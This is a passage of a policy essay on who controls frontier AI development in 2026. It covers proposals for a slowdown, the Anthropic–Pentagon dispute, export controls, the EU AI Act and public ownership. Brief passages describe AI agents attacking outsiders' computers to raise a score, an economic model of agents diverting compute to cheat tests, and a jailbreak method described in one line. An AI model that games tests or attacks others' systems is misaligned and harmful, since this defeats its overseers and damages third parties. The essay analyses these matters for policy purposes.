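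Employees can apply milder pressure by choosing where to work. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He says those companies become much more interested in a practice after a few recruits mention it. This may work for practices that would hurt a company less than losing good engineers, such as publishing more safety research, but a long pause would hurt it far more than losing them.

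### Amodei's essay and the obstacles to a joint slowdown

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. One was recursive self-improvement, in which developers use AI to build better AI, which speeds up progress, and the other was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that he doesn't explain how he reached this forecast.

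Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He argues that an extra year or two now would allow them to reduce the risk greatly. His plan, published on 12 September, had three steps:

- Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
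- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic's only unilateral commitment is to the evaluators, who need not slow it down much. The steps that would slow it more depend on other companies or governments, as Brenner's theory would predict. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Altman promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and that Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Nadella backed independent auditors but said a handful of organisations must not control AI. According to thezvi, the evaluators have not received everything employees can see, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

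American competition law is an obstacle to a joint slowdown. It generally forbids competitors to agree to produce less, since such agreements usually raise prices. Holland & Knight warns that a court could see an agreement to slow AI development as a restriction of output or innovation, and that existing exemptions give only partial protection. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration* (Felstead, 2025) surveys reforms that would create a clearer exemption for cooperation on safety.

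Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss limits together. Altman replied that companies needn't wait for one before starting work on shared safety standards. That may be true of evaluators and monitoring, but a joint limit on training carries much more legal risk. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the sponsors of three state AI safety laws had already urged the developers to slow down together, which federal law may prohibit.

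Governments could remove the obstacle or impose a slowdown themselves, but the two most important, the United States and China, were unwilling. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook". A slowdown would also be hard to verify. The New Indian Express points out that satellites could count the missiles limited by Cold War treaties, but nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement from outside a data centre.

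On 30 November Amodei published a second essay proposing that Congress require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait, with an exemption for safety research. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that he said the wait could grow over time. The gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 roughly indicates how much longer Anthropic would wait if its rivals had to wait too.

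Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly short. He supposes that six more generations of models might come between the start of full self-improvement and a critical level of ability, so waiting 14 days after each would add only 84 days. Tech Trenches adds that outsiders can't check the wait, and that Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work.

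### Why the companies paused

Fear of lawsuits or regulation could explain the timing of OpenAI's decisions. If a company's agents attacked an outsider and the company changed nothing, a court could more easily find it negligent the next time. That fear explains Anthropic's delay of pretraining less well, since Anthropic says no incident prompted the delay. Amodei also argues that obeying an AI safety law should not protect a company from liability, which is an unlikely position for a company that mainly wants to limit its own liability.

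Another explanation is that Anthropic wanted to look responsible before selling shares. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that the company was preparing its offering and leading the AI race when Amodei published his first essay, and argues that the industry shouldn't regulate itself. But Anthropic disclosed the pretraining delay in its October prospectus as a risk to investors, and Amodei publicised it on 30 November, eleven days after the shares began trading. Tech Trenches suspects a sales pitch but accepts that Anthropic probably delayed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

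Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the second essay. Tech Trenches reports that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the essay may not have caused the rise. Still, investors showed no sign of punishing Anthropic for the delay. That makes the delay look less like a sacrifice, but it also counts against the idea that markets immediately penalise any developer that holds back.

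Some critics think the leading developers want to protect their position. Il Foglio describes Amodei's plan as a way to raise rivals' costs, because a restriction that Anthropic has already accepted becomes an advantage once the government imposes it on others. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That is $200 million a year, which is about 0.3 per cent of Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue but would be 40 per cent of the revenue of a developer that earned $500 million. Lawmakers could avoid much of this problem by exempting small developers or having the government pay the evaluators.

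A desire to protect its lead can't explain why Anthropic held Mythos back, since Amodei says the decision reduced that lead. Sincere concern explains the decision better, and also explains why many employees with no public role signed a statement about slowing down. Such concern is compatible with Brenner's theory, which is about what owners can do without falling behind, whatever they want. An owner who is worried but afraid of losing its position would take small steps alone and ask for a law that binds everyone, much as Anthropic has done.

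### Whether markets discipline AI systems

Competition could also affect how the AI systems themselves behave. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models this in a working paper. Pinter is an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks. In his model each firm gives computing capacity to an AI agent, which uses some of it for work that the owner wants and diverts the rest to an unauthorised task, such as passing a test by cheating. The agent values two things:

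agent's reward = (expected share of profit that survives × profit from useful work) + score from the unauthorised task

The agent diverts capacity until the profit lost from one more unit equals the gain in its score. With invented numbers, and with the return on useful work held fixed, this condition could be:

surviving share × return on useful work = 6 ÷ (1 + capacity diverted)

If all the profit survives and the return is 2, the agent diverts 2 units. When agents throughout the economy divert capacity, firms have less useful AI for people to work with, so they want fewer workers, and wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful AI more profitable. If the return rises to 3, the agent diverts only 1 unit. Pinter calls this price discipline.

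But diversion also raises the risk of a common loss, an event that destroys part of the whole economy's output. A 25 per cent chance of losing 80 per cent of output reduces the expected surviving share of profit to 0.8. The agent's score is unaffected, so useful work becomes less attractive and the agent diverts 1.5 units. If this feedback is strong enough, the economy can settle at either a low or a high level of diversion.

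In the basic version of the model, owners also install too much AI. Suppose there are 100 identical firms, and an additional unit of capacity earns its owner 5 while raising expected losses across the economy by 8. The owner bears only 0.08 of that loss, so it installs the unit. If every firm does the same, each gains 5 and loses 8. Everyone would be better off if all the firms made a small cut together. Unlike in Brenner's mechanism, no owner in the model is in danger of losing its business, so even a company as secure as Google could go too fast in this way.

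In Pinter's model, slowing down doesn't always help. In his two-sector example, one sector has too little AI, and a charge on AI capacity raises welfare in one sector but lowers it in the other. Spending more on checking the agents doesn't necessarily help either, though moving some money from new capacity to checking can.

The model does not include rival AI developers deciding whether to pause. Pinter got plausible parameter values by asking frontier AI models. Their central answers implied little diversion for now, but those answers are weak evidence about how safe the AI models are.

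### Technological problems and market problems

*Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, an essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's website, Schneier on Security, distinguishes faults in AI systems from the effects of the incentives under which companies build and use them. The same AI assistant could give a doctor more time with each patient, or let the practice's managers give that doctor five times as many patients and dismiss the other four doctors. Market incentives determine which of these happens.

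The essay criticises proposals to pause research for treating a social problem as a technological one. It argues that society should steer AI towards public benefit instead of slowing it down. It recommends making companies pay for the energy and environmental costs of AI, taxing their profits, enforcing antitrust law and extending directors' duties beyond shareholders.

The attack on Hugging Face involved both kinds of problem. Agents that attack other people's computers to get a better score would be dangerous in a publicly owned laboratory too, and researchers need time to learn how to prevent such attacks. Competition partly determines how quickly a developer gives such agents more capable models. A pause gives researchers time, but the competitive incentives are unchanged when it ends. The essay is therefore right that pausing isn't enough, but this is no reason to reject a pause.

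Strict antitrust enforcement could also prevent developers from agreeing to slow down. The essay's other reforms would make companies pay for more of the harm they cause, but a company that stopped alone could still lose customers to one that continued.

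## Anthropic and the US Defense Department: what a state can demand of an owner

OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their work in 2026 without any law requiring it. That year the US government also tried to make safety decisions for an owner, Anthropic. In February it punished the company for refusing to loosen the limits on its models, and in June it ordered the company to cut off access to two of those models.

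### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the history, most of which neither side disputes. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the department allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system kills people without a human decision.

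In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let it and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei explained in emails that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. Anthropic's view was that AI made kinds of surveillance possible that existing law "was not written to address". Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

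Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but he said the department had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and shut it out of government work, or he might compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make companies prioritise orders for national defence. Lin later pointed out that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger to national security, while the second implied it was essential.

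President Trump acted before the deadline. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February he directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Defense Department and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation a little over an hour later and added that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department the same day.

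The formal designation followed on 3 March. It was based on a four-page memorandum in which Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. On 4 March, Michael wrote in an email to Amodei about the contract, "I think we are very close here."

### Two designations, two courts

Anthropic (2026) explains in a court brief that the department had designated it under two statutes. The company challenged the designations separately. Lin suspended one designation in March and ruled against it on 27 August. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and the Fifth by giving it no notice or chance to respond.

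The statute in Lin's case covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. She held that this refers to covert acts, and that a supplier doesn't become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. The department had also broken its own rules, which require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael had written the assessment instead, while he was still negotiating. He warned in his memorandum that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation, but the government stopped relying on this claim after Anthropic showed that it can't reach a model once the department has installed it. Lin did not order the department to buy anything from Anthropic.

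On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the second designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the question depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority did not doubt the company's good intentions, but noted that it builds restrictions into Claude and thought the department could reasonably fear that it would build in more. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, says the court found it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply altered updates.

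Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In her reading, a supplier that enforces its limits honestly and openly is not the kind of risk that the statute allows blacklisting for, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The department may therefore remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. The September ruling doesn't bar other federal agencies from using Claude. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive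 Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) predicted that it would probably grant the request, because it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Cohen on property as power over people

The philosopher Morris Cohen argued in *Property and Sovereignty* (1927) that owners exercise a kind of public power. Roman lawyers had distinguished *dominium*, an individual's rule over things, from *imperium*, a ruler's power over people. Cohen thought the distinction misleading because an owner's main legal right is to exclude others from a thing, and the owner can make people who need it do something in return for access. Courts and police enforce the exclusion, so the state has in effect delegated some of its power to the owner.

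Cohen concluded that people should judge private property by its effects on those subject to it, as they judge other forms of government, and that legislatures may limit it accordingly. He didn't reject private property, since every society needs some form of government.

Hegseth made a similar complaint in cruder terms when he accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". On Cohen's account, the test is how badly the department needed Claude. There are signs that the need was strong. Hegseth wanted Anthropic to continue the service for six months after he had called it a risk, and he considered compelling it to do so. Lin also cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, began deploying Anthropic's Mythos model in April.

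But Anthropic had little control over the copies of Claude that the department already used. It couldn't see what officials typed, change the model or switch it off. Its two limits were promises in a contract, and if the department had broken them, Anthropic might never have found out. Its main power was over future models, because it could train the next version to refuse certain requests or decline to supply one at all. Cohen's theory therefore fits the dispute best if the property at stake is the ability to make future models, which is also what worried the D.C. Circuit.

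The theory is less help with the government's response. If the state delegates power to owners, it can presumably take some back, but Cohen's argument doesn't settle which official may do so or by what procedure, and most of Lin's ruling is about those questions.

### Hale on who may coerce whom

Robert Hale, an economist and lawyer, made a related argument in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923). The law forbids a hungry man who owns no food from taking a loaf from a shop without the owner's consent. The owner will consent only for money, so the man has to work for someone who will pay him. Hale called this coercion, though he didn't mean that it was always wrong. The worker also coerces the employer by threatening to withhold his labour. Hale argued that every bargain results from such threats, and that the law affects the result by deciding which threats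 each side may make.

Hale's approach suits this dispute because it makes no assumption that the company was free until the government interfered. It asks what each side could threaten, and whether the law permitted the threat:

| Threat | Made by | Position in law |
|---|---|---|
| Not to supply Claude without the two limits | Anthropic | Permitted, unless a valid order compels supply |
| To buy from someone else | Defense Department | Permitted |
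| To exclude Anthropic under the statute in Lin's case | Defense Department | Unlawful, according to Lin |
| To exclude Anthropic under the statute in the D.C. Circuit's case | Defense Department | Lawful, unless the full court reverses the panel |
| To bar military contractors from all business with Anthropic | Hegseth | No basis in statute, as the government conceded |
| To compel supply under the Defense Production Act | Hegseth | Untested, because he did not carry it out |

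The measures also threatened Anthropic with a much larger loss than an ordinary customer could have. An ordinary customer could have threatened only to end the 2025 agreement, which was worth at most $100 million a year. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be twenty times as much. A company willing to give up $100 million to keep a safety limit might well abandon it if keeping it cost $2 billion. Anthropic kept its limits, but smaller suppliers have fewer resources to absorb such losses, and trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment.

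A threat can work even if a court would reject it. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about being associated with it, and contractors began looking for ways to stop using Claude. The government's lawyers later told Lin's court that the designation would not prevent contractors from using Claude for work unrelated to the department, according to a law firm's summary, *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. Until then, contractors had only Hegseth's announcement, in which he said it would.

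Hale's theory explains the bargaining well but not why Lin ruled as she did. Lin objected mainly that the government had used its power to punish speech, which would have been unlawful even if the sums had been small. Deciding which threats the law should allow requires a view about free speech and fair procedure, which Hale's theory does not provide.

### Ownership, contract or public authority

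Nobody disputed that Anthropic owned the weights. Until late February, Anthropic and the department were arguing about contract terms. The dispute became one about public authority when the government took measures that a customer could not. Lin found that these measures were an exercise of "sovereign power, not contractual power".

Using the Defense Production Act would have come closest to affecting ownership. Anthropic would have kept title to Claude but lost the right to set the terms of its military use. It is unclear whether the department could also have used the Act to force Anthropic to train a version that no longer refused certain requests. That would have been a much larger demand, because the department would have directed the company's engineers as well as used its product.

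The department's case rests on democratic control. Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's founders, and Congress has already passed laws on surveillance and the use of force. If every supplier added its own rules, commanders would need to learn a different set for each product. Michael says Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to request an exception. An officer under attack can't wait for the company's answer. A model's refusals are also harder to inspect than a contract clause, so a buyer may reasonably worry about what the supplier will train into the next version.

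These are good reasons for the Defense Department to buy from someone else, and perhaps to keep Claude out of weapons. They don't justify barring a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude for its payroll.

Anthropic's case starts from a seller's ordinary freedom to decline a sale. It had stated its two limits openly and kept to them for two years. During that time, the department gave it a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. One limit was also Anthropic's judgement, as the manufacturer, about what its product could safely do, and Anthropic had tested it. If the department found the terms unacceptable, it could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement. Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, points out that the department used a rarely invoked statute instead.

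The company also had a point about the phrase "all lawful uses", which gives no protection where the law has no rule. An agency might lawfully obtain many separate records about millions of people, and an AI system could combine them into a detailed account of each person's life. This would be a lawful use unless a statute forbade combining the records.

But a contract with one supplier is a weak remedy for a gap in the law. It binds the department only while it uses that supplier, and OpenAI was ready to take Anthropic's place. Congress could pass a law that covers every model. Until it does, a supplier's refusal to allow a use mainly makes that use slower or more expensive and draws public attention to it.

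If the September ruling stands, developers that want military business may train fewer restrictions into their models, because the majority treated openly declared restrictions as grounds for exclusion. Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that American companies risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

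### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June the government objected that Anthropic's safeguards were too easy to get round. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, to a smaller group. On 12 June it received a Commerce Department order, issued under the department's power to control exports, to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

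The Commerce Department ordered the restriction on the models, but the order didn't apply to American users. Anthropic chose to disable the models for everyone and did not try to sort its customers by nationality.

The letter gave no details of the danger, according to Reuters' *US Orders Anthropic To Halt Foreign Access To Its Most Advanced* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round the model's safeguards. It had received only a spoken description of one method, which involved asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. According to *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026), the company replied that other public models could do the same, and that applying this standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments".

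On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (Fortune, 2026). Four days later it lifted the controls on both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). The email security company Paubox reports on its blog that the models returned with new guardrails and classifiers to block jailbreaks.

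Anthropic owned the weights throughout, but for 18 days it could not offer the model to the public as planned. The order worked because the weights were private and one company could switch the service off.

The suspension shows that a government can act on a safety concern within hours, but whether it used that power well is hard to tell. Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the problem minor. The government may have had evidence it couldn't publish, but it gave the company no detailed written reasons. Officials and Anthropic then settled the matter privately, so outsiders can't judge how serious the flaw was or how much the new safeguards helped.

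### Laws that take one decision from the owner

A law can give a particular safety decision to someone other than the asset's owner and state in advance when they may make it. The owner then knows what to expect and keeps the asset, which it would lose in a public purchase or seizure.

The European Commission has had such powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, under the EU's AI Act. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model when the developer's documents don't show whether the model complies with the law, or to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a risk of serious harm on a large scale. The Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. Article 93 lets it require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw the model from the European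 market.

The Commission makes these decisions, and the developer can challenge them in the EU's courts. A developer that refuses access or ignores a measure faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic's revenue for a full year matched its rate in the third quarter of 2026, about $68 billion a year, its maximum fine would be about $2 billion. A company might pay that to keep a very profitable model on sale, so the power to withdraw the model matters more. Neither power lets the Commission stop a training run in the United States. The Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it would not have settled the argument between Anthropic and the Defense Department.

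Illinois takes a smaller decision from the owner, whether to have its safety practices checked, by requiring frontier developers to undergo outside audits. A developer that refused the audit would break state law, and the usual sanction is a civil penalty. The auditor reports on the developer's practices, but the developer still decides whether to release the model. The audit's effect therefore depends on whether a regulator, customer or court sees a bad report and has the power to act on it.

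The White House accord of 29 September leaves every decision with the companies that signed it. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed with President Trump to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord. He called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company that ignored it would mainly risk its reputation.

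Hale would have doubted that the signatories' consent was entirely free. By the time they signed, the government had ordered federal agencies to drop one of them and had suspended that signatory's newest models on a few hours' notice. The others could take this into account even if the government threatened no one. This pressure may make the accord more effective than its wording suggests, but it could just as easily serve a purpose unrelated to safety, because the accord does not limit what officials may ask for.

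## Public shares, nationalisation and democratic control: proposals to change the owner

In its dispute with Anthropic, the US government tried to direct a private owner. Other people would rather change the owner. Their proposals range from a gift of a few shares to full nationalisation, and they would move different rights out of the bundle that makes up ownership. Those differences largely determine who could stop a dangerous training run:

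| Proposal | What changes hands | Who could stop a training run |
|---|---|---|
| Small public stake without votes | Part of the income | The company's managers and board, as now |
| Half the shares, with votes | Half the income and half the votes | The managers, or a majority of a board on which public directors have half the seats |
| Nationalisation | Title to the company | The government, or an agency it sets up |
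| Non-profit or cooperative | The right to choose the board | A board that answers to members or to a mission |
| Public model | Nothing, since a public body makes its own model | The public body, for its own runs only |
| Stakeholder control | The choice of objectives | An assembly of the people affected, if the law lets it halt a run |

### A stake that brings only income

OpenAI has itself proposed a mild version of public ownership in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), a set of policy ideas that includes a Public Wealth Fund in which every citizen would have a stake. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* describes the fund as a response to the prospect that most wealth will go to whoever owns the machines.

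OpenAI has also discussed giving the US government 5 per cent of its shares. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*, citing the Financial Times, says Altman wants every leading American developer to contribute the same proportion to a fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth. At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, a 5 per cent stake would be worth about $42.6 billion. Free Press Journal reports that the two sides had discussed a stake of 1 to 5 per cent, which OpenAI would donate, but had not agreed final terms. TechSpot describes the talks as largely conceptual.

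Dividing $42.6 billion of shares among about 340 million Americans would give each person $125 worth. If the fund paid out 5 per cent of its value annually, each person would get about $6 a year.

Such a stake would not help the government stop a training run, and it might make officials less willing to use the powers they already have. If a safety order reduced a developer's value by $100 billion, a government with 5 per cent of the shares would lose $5 billion by issuing it, and one with half would lose $50 billion.

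Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that a government can't credibly be a company's shareholder, customer, regulator and competition authority at once unless firm barriers separate the roles. He suspects that companies may offer a small stake as political insurance, because it costs them less than strict regulation or a forced break-up. The timing of OpenAI's talks gives this some support. Tom's Hardware notes that news of the talks appeared days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6, and TechSpot reports that Altman suggested a stake could improve relations between the industry and its regulators.

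Kalash would put the shares in a fund separate from the ministries that regulate or buy AI. He would cap or suspend the fund's votes and rule out any automatic rescue of a failing company. These limits would make it harder for ministers to censor a model or protect a favoured company, but they would leave the fund with no say over training. Kalash accepts this because he wants legislators to make the safety rules, and independent regulators and courts to enforce them.

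He also thinks governments should ask for more than shares when they supply a developer with public compute, energy or contracts. They could demand safety testing, access for researchers, or escrow, in which a third party holds the developer's safety documents in case the developer fails. These terms could be worth more than a dividend to a government worried about dangerous models.

### Half the shares, with votes

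Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to have both income from AI companies and control over them. He argues in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that developers built AI from humanity's books, songs, code and conversations, mostly without permission or payment. On 18 June 2026 he introduced a bill that, according to its published summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would apply to companies with at least $200 million in annual receipts from AI services, computing infrastructure, data centres or advanced robotics. These companies would have to pay a one-time tax of half their equity, in shares.

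*An End to AI Competition?*, a critical analysis from the think tank American Action Forum, explains how the tax would work. A company with 100 shares would issue 100 new ones to the Treasury, so an investor's 10 per cent stake would fall to 5 per cent. The rule would cover every class of share and any later issue. At Anthropic, it could therefore give the fund half of the special shares that let the trust and the founders choose directors, if the law counted shares with no claim on profits as equity.

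Senator Bernie Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5 per cent annual dividend could pay every American more than $1,000. The arithmetic is right, since 5 per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million people. If the same companies gave up 5 per cent of their shares, as Altman suggests for the leading developers, the annual payment would be about $100.

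It is less clear where the cash would come from. Fortune (2026) pointed out in June that OpenAI and Anthropic were not profitable. Sanders replied that the public could not lose money because it would not be buying the stock: "We're getting it." But a company without profits is unlikely to pay dividends, so the fund would presumably have to sell shares, which would reduce its votes. Selling 5 per cent of its holding every year would reduce a 50 per cent stake to about 30 per cent after ten years.

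A seven-member commission would run the fund and cast its votes. The president would nominate the members from names supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party, and one seat would be reserved for an expert in AI safety. The commission's goals would be worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency.

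Sanders says the public's directors would hold half the board seats and could block harmful decisions. Half is enough to block anything that needs the board's approval, because a tied vote normally fails. But managers can usually start and continue a training run without asking the board, so the public's directors would need one more vote to halt a run that the managers wanted to finish. If the company's rules required the board to approve every large run in advance, a tie would prevent the run. That rule could matter more for safety than the exact size of the public's stake.

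The public's directors would have to pursue the commission's goals even when they conflicted with the company's financial interests. Shareholders could not sue them for doing so, or sue other directors who agreed with them. American Action Forum sees this as a threat to sound management. It has an advantage for safety, because a director could vote to abandon a profitable but dangerous run without fearing a lawsuit.

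The think tank also warns that one owner with the same agenda in every boardroom could lead competitors to coordinate, as they would have to for a joint slowdown. In the earlier example of two developers competing for a prize worth 10, a fund with half of each would get 5 if both paused, 2 if only one raced, and −1 if both raced. The fund collects half the prize whoever wins, so it gains nothing from a race. But the bill would forbid the commission to use its votes to coordinate how companies compete. The think tank doubts that anyone could enforce this ban, but if a court did, the ban might rule out the joint pause that common ownership would otherwise make attractive.

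The bill is unlikely to become law, according to Fortune. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, called the plan a "stupidity tax" (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* agrees with Sanders that the concentration of power and wealth is the most urgent risk from AI, but reaches a "vastly different conclusion" about the solution.

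### What a government would get by nationalising a developer

In May 2026 Taimur Baig, chief economist at the Singaporean bank DBS, and Anthony Annett, a former International Monetary Fund economist, proposed nationalising parts of the AI industry. DBS's *AI and National Interest with Dr. Anthony Annett* lists their main arguments as public safety, strategic importance, fairness and a "common imperative". They compared AI to nuclear technology, which governments control because it can produce both electricity and bombs. They also feared that a few companies would use their economic power to gain political power.

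The Business Times' *Who should own AI?* argues that "nationalise AI" is too vague, because the industry has layers that need different treatment. Nationalising the thousands of small companies that build applications on other companies' models would do little to prevent a catastrophe. The article treats chips and data centres as a supply-chain problem that export controls and testing standards can handle. Only the most capable models resemble nuclear technology, and the comparison is imperfect because nobody can guard code that is already on millions of laptops the way inspectors guard uranium.

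The distinction between layers is useful, but the article may have put chips in the wrong one. Chips are the part of the industry most like uranium, because officials can count and guard them. The point about laptops is right for published weights but much weaker for the strongest private models, because their developers still hold the only authorised copies.

The article also predicts that state-owned laboratories would make slower progress and produce less capable models. Whether that is a drawback depends on the reason for nationalising. For someone who wants a pause, slower progress would be the aim, so long as developers in other countries slowed down too.

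Buying a developer would be expensive. The US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property, so OpenAI could have cost about $852 billion at its March valuation. Under two proposals, the government would take ownership after the price falls. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that if taxpayers have to bail out the industry after a crash, they should get ownership in return, unlike in 2008. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) recommend turning both companies into public projects if investors lose faith in them. Investors have not rejected Anthropic so far, as its shares have traded publicly since November.

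Owning the company would let a minister or public agency order a run to stop, but it would not give the government control of everything the company depends on. Anthropic rents much of its compute from SpaceX, so the government would inherit a lease that SpaceX could end. Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's models until 2032 and could keep using them unless the government also cancelled the licence. Staff could resign, as OpenAI's threatened to do in 2023. To stop work on a particular model permanently, the government would have to keep control of the copies and prevent the people who made it from starting again elsewhere.

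A public owner might also have less reason to refuse a dangerous use. If the government had owned Anthropic in February 2026, the president could have appointed managers who would allow the two uses of Claude that the company had denied the Defense Department.

The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the policy analyst Adam Thierer, rejects both full nationalisation and public equity stakes. Thierer describes markets as a process of discovery, in which companies try out ideas and customers decide which ones succeed. If the government owned AI companies, he argues, officials would have to choose which companies and technical approaches to support. He expects existing companies to use their political connections to keep out new ones, and notes that almost nobody had heard of some of today's leading developers a few years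 ago. He prefers taxes and regulations that apply to everyone.

Trial and error works well for finding out which programming assistant people like, but not whether a model can cause a disaster, because the people harmed may not be customers and the mistake may be impossible to correct. Thierer's warning about political favouritism is harder to answer. The government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk during a contract dispute without owning any of the company, and board seats would have let the government apply the same pressure less publicly.

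### Collective ownership and control

The political theorist Markus Furendal (2024) observes in *Collective ownership of AI* that nobody can own AI in the broadest sense, because it is a set of mathematical and statistical methods. People can own particular models, the companies that make them, and perhaps the data. The public could acquire a share of these in many ways, such as a citizens' fund that holds company shares, worker cooperatives, or prizes for inventions that everyone may then use.

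Furendal doubts that ownership reliably brings control. A listed company may have millions of shareholders, but its managers run it. Similarly, if citizens do not control their government, nationalisation can give control of a company to a small political elite. The senator's bill partly has this problem, because voters would own half of each company through a fund whose commissioners they did not elect.

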